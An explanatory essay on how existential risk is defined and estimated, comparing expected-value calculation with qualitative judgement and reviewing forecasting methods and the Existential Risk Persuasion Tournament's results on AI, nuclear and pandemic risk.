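# Expected-value calculation and qualitative judgement in assessing existential risk

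## What existential risk is and why assessors disagree about method

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), extreme climate change and asteroid impacts. Scholars have studied these dangers as a single field only since about 2000, and they still disagree about how to assess them. One school estimates the probability of each danger and the loss it would cause, multiplies the two and compares the results. The other considers these numbers too unreliable to base a decision on. It describes scenarios, looks for weaknesses that would let a disaster spread, and applies precaution. Assessors also disagree, before any calculation, about which outcomes to include.

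### Which outcomes count

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe is human extinction, but even that needs some qualification. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. It also has to exclude the case where our descendants evolve into another species and flourish, since that would not be a disaster.

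A definition limited to extinction also leaves out cases that seem about as bad. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, makes rebellion impossible through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Humanity loses most of what it has to lose when the regime takes hold, long before the eruption causes its extinction.

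The philosopher Nick Bostrom's founding definition is broad enough to cover such a regime. In *Existential Risks* (2002) he distinguished between endurable risks, which people can recover from or learn to live with, and terminal risks, which annihilate their victims or cripple them irreversibly. He defined an existential risk as a terminal risk on a global scale. His 2013 revision covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". For Bostrom, desirable development centres on technological maturity, which is roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature.

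In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and Greaves treats the two wordings as essentially equivalent. The word "potential" causes difficulty in both. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over but leaves a slight chance of escape. If potential means the best future still possible, the regime has destroyed none of it, because escape remains possible. Yet almost everyone would want to prevent such a takeover for the same reasons they want to prevent extinction.

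Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees, and proposed a definition that uses expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A £400 bicycle with a 5 per cent yearly chance of theft carries an expected loss of 0.05 × £400 + 0.95 × £0 = £20 a year. A £30 lock that halves the chance of theft cuts the expected loss by £10 a year, which covers its price in three years.

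On their proposal, an existential catastrophe is any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. The takeover by a regime with a slight chance of escape now counts as one. If that chance later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because it removes most of the remaining expected value. Greaves makes the test more exact by comparing the fall in expected value with the fall that immediate, painless extinction would cause. She leaves open how large the fraction must be, and it could be 90 per cent or 50 per cent.

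These definitions give different results for permanent technological stagnation. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, describe a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for another billion years without major technological progress. This is not a catastrophe under the extinction definition, but Bostrom's definition makes it an existential catastrophe, in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone this century. Under Ord's definition, the answer depends on what humanity's potential is, which he would leave to a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion held once humanity is safe. He fairly clearly leans towards counting stagnation as a catastrophe, though, since he warns against futures in which people willingly give up further technological progress.

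The expected-value definition gives no single answer either. The table below uses invented figures for three assessors who consider the news that stagnation has become permanent. A future of full technological development is worth 100, and extinction is worth 0.

| Assessor | Value of stagnation | Probability of stagnation beforehand | Expected value before | Expected value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
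| Prizes progress, thinks the odds even | 10 | 50% | 55 | 10 | 82% |
| Content with a stable world, thinks the odds even | 80 | 50% | 90 | 80 | 11% |
| Prizes progress, already expects stagnation | 10 | 95% | 14.5 | 10 | 31% |

At a threshold of 50 per cent, only the assessor who prizes progress and thought the odds were even has witnessed an existential catastrophe, and at 90 per cent none of them has. The pessimist does not count stagnation as a catastrophe at either threshold, even though she thinks it just as bad, because she had so little hope to begin with that its arrival barely lowers her expectations. The classification therefore depends on the assessor's prior expectations as well as her values, so two people who share every moral belief can still disagree about it.

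Definitions also differ on whether the loss must be permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who, this century, creates more tortured people than are expected to live after 2200, and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction, so the episode meets the expected-value test, but Bostrom's definition excludes it because humanity recovers. Greaves considers the case unrealistic, and suggests that it may be worth requiring permanence simply to keep attention on the dangers people actually fear.

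A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people or civilisation worldwide, from which recovery may be possible. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* says that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used the term loosely, for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Other authors set a numerical threshold, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. Cremer and Kemp observe that most definitions include the great disasters of the past, such as the Black Death. In common usage, every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes would not be existential. Assessors disagree about whether anyone can tell in advance which ones would be.

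### What the probabilities mean

The bicycle owner's 5 per cent chance of theft is a frequency probability, the share of a long run of similar cases in which an event occurs. Insurers can estimate it by counting stolen bicycles. There are no past human extinctions to count, so an assessor who puts a number on the risk of one is normally stating a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly she believes that it will happen.

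Subjective probabilities, unlike counts, can be distorted by mood. Greaves remarks that a bad day might make someone far gloomier about the future of humanity, but that the bad day should not therefore count as an existential catastrophe. She prefers evidential probability, the degree of belief that the available evidence supports. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind objective probabilities, which are chances that exist whether or not anyone has evidence of them. The difference matters in a case such as a secret and unbreakable dictatorship, where the objective chance of recovery is close to zero but the public still has reason to hope. Assessors have direct access only to their own beliefs. They can try to bring those beliefs into line with the evidence, but they have no independent measure of the evidential probability to check them against.

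President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves takes the remark to suggest that it makes sense to speak of chances for political events too. That may well be right, but there was only one such crisis, and it ended without war, which is compatible with odds of war of either one in three or one in a thousand.

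The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations in which people can measure the odds, either by reasoning, as with a fair die, or by counting past cases, and "uncertainty" for situations in which they can do neither. By Knight's usage, bicycle theft is a risk but extinction through a new technology is an uncertainty, which makes "existential risk" largely a misnomer. Defenders of subjective probability reply that a person who must act will behave as if she held some odds, and may as well state them. Most existential risks involve what later writers call "deep uncertainty", a harder situation in which the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

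### The case for calculating

Funders have to divide limited resources among different risks. By Cremer and Kemp's count of December 2021, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI (not all of it about existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. Funders who divide money this way have ranked the dangers, even if they never put numbers on them. Advocates of calculation want the ranking written down so that colleagues can ask why one danger receives twice as much as another.

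Describing risks in words can also hide disagreement. Two advisers may both call a catastrophe "unlikely" when one means a chance of one in ten and the other one in ten thousand, and leave the meeting believing they agree. Ord suspects that some people avoid numbers because vague language keeps them from being pinned down. He says he would love to be pinned down, so that others can see his estimates and improve on them.

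Another argument for expected-value calculation is that it accounts for the size of the loss. In ordinary speech, people can easily dismiss a danger that probably will not materialise, and multiplying its probability by the size of the loss corrects for that. Greaves finds it plausible that even a tiny reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe would have very high expected value. Bostrom takes this reasoning to its extreme with his enormous figures for future lives, and much of the opposition to the method is to the conclusions it reaches with figures that large.

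### Cremer and Kemp's case against

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, writing as researchers in the field at centres in Oxford and Cambridge, criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach. This set of ideas combines the study of extinction with hope for a technologically advanced future with vast numbers of happy inhabitants. But much of their argument applies to anyone who uses calculation to assess existential risk.

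Cremer and Kemp complain first that definitions of existential risk are vague. Definitions that refer to the "drastic" destruction of potential, or the loss of a "large" fraction of expected value, do not specify how drastic or how large. They also do not specify how sure the assessor must be that the loss is permanent, or how probable the event must be before it deserves attention. Without these thresholds, Cremer and Kemp argue, no second team can repeat an assessment, and its reception depends on whether the reader shares the assessor's assumptions. They also find Ord's order of work impossible to follow, because humanity cannot identify the threats to its potential first and decide only later, in the Long Reflection, what that potential is. Newspapers have shown the same confusion by repeatedly reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

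Greaves accepts that the threshold is vague but sees no harm in this, since the concept is vague in the same way. She seems to be right when the task is only to compare two dangers, because a calculation multiplies the probability of a loss by its size, and the product is the same whether or not anyone calls the loss existential. The threshold causes problems earlier, when assessors use it to choose which dangers to study at all. A more serious problem is that someone must judge what the future is worth, and no wording of the definition can remove that need.

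Computing an expected value requires choosing a conception of value, and Cremer and Kemp fear that a small group's moral preference will look objective once it is expressed as a figure. Probabilities have a similar effect, because lay readers see a number as a sign of scientific credibility, even though nobody knows how to check the accuracy of an estimate such as Ord's. Cremer and Kemp grant that expected value is a useful theoretical tool in many settings, but object that the field relies on it where information about probabilities is poorest. In such cases, a tiny chance of a vast loss can outweigh everything else, so they suggest a plausibility test to screen out dangers that are little more than speculation. In *Democratising Risk*, the book version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) again call the method hard to justify and say that it draws the field away from best practice in climate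 science and disaster risk reduction.

This is a less clear objection to calculation than they suggest. They themselves prefer Bostrom's openly stated values to more neutral-sounding definitions, because readers can more easily reject a commitment they can see. The same holds for numbers. An assessor who writes "stagnation: 10, full development: 100" makes her values easier to challenge than one who expresses a similar judgement by writing that stagnation would be "a tragedy for humanity". The complaint does establish that a single figure, published without its assumptions, can mislead more than the same judgement in words.

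Cremer and Kemp's remaining complaint is that most texts on existential risk consider hazards one at a time, such as pandemics, AI, nuclear war, climate and asteroids. Researchers in disaster risk reduction instead divide a risk into hazard (the harmful event), vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do harm) and exposure (the people and systems within its reach). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change adds response risk, the danger that countermeasures create. A hazard that looks modest alone may be catastrophic under certain conditions. Cremer and Kemp give the example of stratospheric aerosol injection, the release of particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and mask global warming. It does not appear to pose a direct threat of global catastrophe. But if a nuclear war or a solar flare put the system out of action for a long period, the masked warming would return rapidly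 on top of the first disaster, a combination that an analyst who scores war and climate separately would miss.

They add that the list of hazards narrows the choice of remedies. An assessor who assumes that dangerous technologies will arrive whatever anyone does has little reason to ask whether to stop them or how to reduce people's exposure to them. They cite weather modification as evidence against that assumption. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, and a 1976 convention against hostile uses of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. This case is enough to show that assessors need to argue for inevitability rather than assume it, though it does not show that states would give up a weapon of greater strategic value.

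Their complaint about interactions is the hardest to answer with better numbers of the same kind. An assessor can publish her values and widen her ranges, but if she has left out how one disaster sets off another, estimating each disaster more precisely will not correct the omission.

### Where the camps overlap

Neither side keeps strictly to its own method. Ord's framework goes beyond a plain list of hazards by including risk factors, which are conditions that raise the probability of an existential catastrophe without directly causing one. His leading example is war between great powers. Cremer and Kemp think he separates direct risks from risk factors more sharply than anyone's knowledge allows, but they recommend studying more of what he calls risk factors.

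The critics also consider likelihood. Cremer and Kemp would replace the question of whether something is an existential risk with the question of how much a process or event raises the overall likelihood of human extinction, and by what plausible pathways. Answering that means estimating a quantity, even if the result is only a rough ordering. They still want hazards studied, and they ask for a procedure that others can repeat. Structured expert elicitation, a set procedure for drawing probability judgements from several experts and combining them, partly provides this. A critic can accept it as a disciplined record of opinion without accepting that its output is precise enough to multiply by the value of the whole future.

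There is also agreement on vocabulary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means. Cremer and Kemp would go further and separate the study of how catastrophes and extinction happen from the ethics of extinction and the question of which futures are good. They admit that the separation cannot be complete, because someone has to judge whether a countermeasure is worth its cost, and they would have such judgements made democratically.

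An assessor of either persuasion has the same work to do:

1. Estimate how likely the catastrophe is, or explain why no number is defensible.
2. Value what it would destroy, and state whose values these are.
3. Describe scenarios, vulnerabilities and exposure where numbers give out.
4. Trace how nuclear, biological, AI and climate dangers affect one another.
5. Combine them without counting the same danger twice.
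6. Choose what to do while the probabilities remain unreliable.
7. Put the assessment to use in a government or a company.

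## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

Researchers have applied nearly every known method of estimating probability to existential risk, from studying the geological record to surveying people at conferences. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims covering 13 kinds of hazard. Some of the claims concern human extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or a lesser disaster, and some concern events of unspecified severity, so the figures cannot be compared directly.

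The review rated each method on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the limited evidence. Uncertainty is how well it handles and reports doubt about the result. Accessibility is whether the small research groups in this field can apply it, and utility is whether the result helps to set priorities or choose a policy. The ratings are informal and concern the quality of the procedure, since nobody can rate these methods by their record of predicting extinctions.

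### Frequencies and near misses

An assessor with a long enough record can estimate the probability of a catastrophe from how often it has happened. If a type of volcanic eruption has happened ten times in a million years, its probability is about one in 100,000 a year, provided that the causes of the eruptions have not changed. Researchers have used this method for asteroids, supervolcanoes, solar storms and even nuclear war.

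The historical record is often too short to estimate a catastrophe's probability by counting past events. Beard and colleagues give the example of asteroids that strike with a true probability of 0.004 a year. There is a 67 per cent chance that a century of observation contains no strike (0.996 multiplied by itself 100 times), and an assessor who counted only strikes would then put the probability at zero. Counting near misses can improve the estimate. Suppose that 40 such asteroids came close to the Earth during the century, and that the geometry implies one hit for every hundred approaches. The expected number of strikes is then 0.4 a century, which matches the true probability of 0.004 a year.

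To estimate the probability of nuclear war, which cannot be calculated from geometry, researchers can use the false alarms and crises they have documented that might have led to a launch. Someone must judge how near each came to a launch, and the estimate can be no more reliable than that judgement.

Assessors can also extrapolate from small disasters to large ones by assuming that disaster sizes follow a regular pattern. Under a power law, the frequency of events that kill more than x people is proportional to x^−α, where α is a constant estimated from past events. Suppose that attacks killing more than 1,000 people happen once a decade. An attack that kills a billion is a million times larger. If α is 0.5, attacks of at least that size happen once in 10,000 years, and if α is 1, once in 10 million years. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed a power law for deaths from biological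 warfare and terrorism. Another researcher assumed that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential distribution, under which very large events are far rarer. Data on small disasters rarely show which distribution is right for disasters large enough to cause extinction.

Researchers can disagree even when the historical record is fairly rich. When the geophysicist Jeffrey Love compared his estimate for a great solar storm with a colleague's, he could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". The record is also biased, because nobody would be here to observe an event that had wiped out our ancestors. Observers will find no such events in their past, whether they are common or rare. Researchers call this effect the anthropic shadow, and most estimates ignore it. Past rates may also be a poor guide because conditions change.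 Laboratories have generally become safer, which should lower the risk of a pathogen escaping below its historical rate, but air travel, megacities and factory farming may have made natural pandemics more dangerous.

### Chains of conditional probabilities

An event that has never happened may still be the last step in a sequence of events that have. The assessor then multiplies conditional probabilities, each of which is the chance of one step given that the earlier steps have occurred:

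P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The engineer Martin Hellman used a chain of four steps to estimate the probability of a nuclear war resulting from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Beard and colleagues observe that he openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

Their most striking example of failure concerns gain-of-function research on influenza, in which scientists alter a virus to learn what would make it more dangerous. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who were worried about this research, and Ron Fouchier, who conducted it, used the same simple model: someone catches the virus in a laboratory, and then biosecurity fails and it spreads outside. Their estimates of the risk of a pandemic differed by a factor of more than ten million, as far apart as once in a thousand years and once in ten billion years. Such gaps arise easily when a model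 multiplies probabilities, because the errors multiply too. If one person's estimates are 3,200 times higher than another's on each of two steps, their final estimates will differ by a factor of about ten million.

An onlooker can at least see which steps the two sides dispute, and could ask for better data on laboratory infections. Ranges need more care than single figures, though, because multiplying the upper ends of three ranges gives a worst case that is much less likely than it looks. If each of three independent steps has a one in 20 chance of exceeding its upper end, the chance that all three do so is only one in 8,000.

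### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree, which safety engineers developed to study system failures, covers every route to disaster that the analyst can think of, whereas a chain follows only one. The analyst starts from the failure and works backwards, asking what could cause it and then what could cause each of those causes. If several causes must all occur, she joins them with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities. If any one is enough, she uses an "or" gate, adding the probabilities and subtracting the overlap. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and a colleague built a fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which one side launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. A tree also helps with prevention, since the analyst can change one component and see how far the total probability falls.

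Multiplying the probabilities in the tree gives the wrong answer when the causes are not independent. Suppose that a false alarm leads to disaster only if two checks both fail, and that each fails once in a hundred times for reasons of its own. Multiplying gives a probability of one in 10,000 that both fail. But if a power cut, with a probability of one in 1,000, would also disable both checks, the probability is about 11 in 10,000, which is eleven times as high.

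A Bayesian network can represent the power cut properly. Each node is a variable, such as "power cut" or "first check fails", and arrows run from causes to effects. A table at each node lists the probability of each state of that variable for every combination of its causes' states. The analyst can also reason backwards from effects. If she learns that the first check has failed, the probability of a power cut rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and the probability that the second check has failed too rises from 1.1 per cent to about 10 per cent. She can therefore use near misses to revise the estimate.

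A Bayesian network requires a great many probabilities. A node with ten causes, each either present or absent, needs a table with 1,024 rows. Where data are scarce, the analyst estimates these probabilities from judgement, and her starting assumptions may then determine the result. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly.

Some teams instead take large models built for another purpose, such as climate models or simulations of pandemic influenza, and adapt them to extreme cases. This can be very rigorous when the researchers know the model well. But most of these models were not designed for catastrophes, so catastrophic results appear as outliers, and researchers argue about whether an outlier reflects a real risk or a fault in the model.

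### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Any of these methods can produce a very small number, and very small numbers need a further correction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. A scientific report gives P(X|A), the probability of X given A, but a person deciding what to do needs P(X):

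P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so refining the original calculation would barely change the answer.

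A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is a modest estimate for scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions from biomedical journals, which suggests that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study found errors, largely from rounding and transcription, in roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

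One way to estimate P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, is to divide the argument into its background theory, the model derived from it, and the calculations. If the theory has a 99.9 per cent chance of being adequate, the model a 99 per cent chance given the theory, and the calculations a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the whole argument has about a 98.8 per cent chance of being sound. The chance of a flaw is then about 12 in a thousand, which raises the corrected risk in the example to about 12 in a million.

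One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than reported. This is true for middling probabilities, but a risk reported as one in a billion can't be much lower. Another objection is that the correction makes reassurance impossible, since every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If it reaches the same conclusion and also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the corrected risk falls to about two in a billion. This works only if the two arguments are independent, and arguments from the same discipline often share a theory.

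The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand for illustration and concede that nobody is likely to have an accurate value. Using one in a million instead reduces the total from about one in a million to about two in a billion. An estimate based on physics can thus vary by a factor of 500 depending on a guess. The correction matters less for larger risks. With the same assumptions about flaws, a reported risk of 10 per cent becomes 9.99 per cent.

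### Individual judgement

For many hazards, judgement is the only basis for an estimate. Of the 66 sources in Beard and colleagues' review, 45 per cent relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI, which many researchers in the field consider the most serious danger.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gives a well-known estimate of one in six for the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, including about 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war. On these figures, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe, which clearly matters to anyone deciding how to divide money between the two risks. Ord gives reasons for his views but doesn't use a formula to derive the numbers from them, so another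 assessor with the same evidence might reasonably arrive at quite different numbers.

Assessors can make such judgements easier to check in several ways. They can divide the danger into mutually exclusive threats and estimate each one, or imagine as many extinction scenarios as possible and estimate what share of all futures they represent. In evidential reasoning, the assessor states how strongly each piece of evidence supports survival and extinction. She might judge that human adaptability gives 30 per cent support to our surviving the next thousand years and 10 per cent to our extinction, leaving 60 per cent uncommitted. Beard and colleagues found no good use of any of these methods in the literature on existential risk. They also found that few assessors had trained themselves to judge their own uncertainty, although a few hours of practice would help most people.

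Someone with no specific evidence can use the doomsday argument. In the astrophysicist Richard Gott's version, we have no reason to think that we live at a special point in human history, so the chance that we live in its last fortieth is only 2.5 per cent. If we do, the future is at most one thirty-ninth as long as the past. Gott took humanity to be about 200,000 years old and concluded that the chance of humanity dying out within roughly 5,100 years is less than 2.5 per cent. Another author used a doomsday argument to reach a 20 per cent chance of extinction within the next century. Beard and colleagues rate this type of argument very low for rigour, but they would still let it inform a prior, the probability an assessor holds before looking at the evidence. Priors matter more than usual in assessing existential risk because assessors will get so little evidence with which to correct them.

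### Surveys and structured elicitation

Averaging many opinions should cancel some individual errors, provided that people judge independently and are right slightly more often than wrong. Surveys of experts became the usual source of estimates of AI risk. But respondents often answer at conferences, among colleagues who have read the same papers, and averaging does not cancel errors they all share.

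Multiplying the median estimates for two events can also give a different result from multiplying each expert's estimates first and then taking the median. Suppose three experts put the probability of superintelligence at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and the probability that it would then cause extinction at 1, 40 and 10 per cent. Multiplying the two medians gives 5 per cent. The experts' own products are 0.9, 20 and 1 per cent, with a median of 1 per cent.

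Structured elicitation is meant to improve on a plain survey of experts. The statistician Roger Cooke's method tests experts on questions whose answers are already known and gives more weight to those who do well. In the Delphi technique, experts answer, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and answer again over two or more rounds. The newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts argue directly and does not push them towards consensus. However, nobody can test an expert's accuracy on extinctions, a panel's estimates depend on who chose its members, and discussion sometimes makes a group's views more extreme.

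The questioner can also influence the result. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, and found that many tended to deny it could happen. After he challenged them to name a fundamental reason why it was impossible and asked them to imagine what properties such a disease would need, they gave useful answers with a fair degree of consensus. One still considered it impossible, but could now explain that this was because they expected public health measures to always stop the disease in time. The experts still refused to be quoted because they feared for their reputations.

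Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified them by tracking thousands of predictions about world events, and found that they could outperform professional intelligence analysts. Their advantage shrank considerably when the events were more than a year away. Prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of an event, also work best over short periods, and a market on human extinction could never pay the people who correctly bet that it would happen.

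The ratings by Beard and colleagues are as follows.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday and similar arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models, including chains | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | High | High | Very low | High |
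| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and related methods | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The three methods with the best overall scores are also among the hardest to apply, which helps explain why researchers so often use easier ones. Beard and colleagues complain that weak estimates keep circulating even where better ones exist. An estimate of "3 per cent" does not by itself show whether it comes from a well-tested model or a hunch. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports how likely a finding is separately from how confident it is in the evidence.

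### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most ambitious elicitation of this kind so far. It recruited 169 superforecasters and experts, but its posts differ on how many there were of each. One written with Bridget Williams lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while another written with Rose Hadshar lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

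Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts to argue and forecast again, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts, and for persuasive arguments. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* remarks that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe, since even the Black Death took longer than five years.

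The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it give these median forecasts for 2100, except for the experts' figure for AI, which comes from Astral Codex Ten.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
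| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters differed most over AI. In relative terms, they differed almost as much over nuclear war, where the experts' estimate was about seven times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for AI. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. Both patterns suggest that general outlook explains much of the disagreement, since knowing about machine learning should have little effect on someone's view of nuclear winter.

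The superforecasters and Ord also ranked the dangers differently. The superforecasters put extinction by nuclear war at about seven times the probability of extinction by an engineered pathogen. Ord puts existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about thirty times the probability of existential catastrophe from nuclear war. His figures include catastrophes that leave survivors, so they are not strictly comparable with the superforecasters', but only a very large number of such cases could account for the reversed order.

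Participants in the tournament barely changed their minds, despite four months of discussion and payment for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal paper on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants weighed the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about dates so distant that they won't be embarrassed by the outcome. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

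The tournament's format may be partly responsible. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions when a few central disagreements about AI needed most of the time. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament. Other participants described slow exchanges of written comments with strangers whose notes were hard to follow.

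The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members treat existential risk as a priority. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those who already took such dangers most seriously.

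In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, estimates of the probability of extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when the researchers asked for odds ("one in so many") rather than percentages, which is the difference between 5 per cent and one in 20 million. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament had not tested this. The public's answers were also hard to reconcile with one another. The median respondent expected extinction in the year 2500 but only 9 billion more births. Williams notes that about 130 million people are born each year, and at that rate 9 billion births would take about 70 years.

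### What short-run accuracy shows about the long run

Before the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The first feedback came in 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each part of a question separately, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

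Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups had overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

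Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is good evidence for pooling opinions. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that many of the questions concerned improbable events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change will do well on such questions until a catastrophe happens, so a high score on them is weak evidence of insight into extinction.

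The institute also tested whether forecasters' accuracy was correlated with their views on long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The experts were less surprised by AI's progress, but this does not by itself show that their forecasts of extinction are more reliable. The four benchmarks measure how quickly AI becomes capable, while a forecast of extinction also depends on what capable systems would do and whether people could stop them. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people across most intellectual work, would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by AI rose only from 0.38 to 1 per cent.

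Humanity's survival to 2100 would provide little evidence about which forecasts of extinction were more accurate. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction by AI at 3 per cent gives survival a 97 per cent chance, and one who puts it at 0.38 per cent gives survival a 99.62 per cent chance, so survival would favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. The questions that resolve in 2030 will test forecasts over eight years instead of three, which should at least show whether forecasting skill lasts that long.

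### Should anyone publish a probability of extinction by AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they reason that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no similar past events to count, as insurers do, and no accepted theory like the laws of motion that astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path. They therefore rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check their skill at judging rare and unprecedented events.

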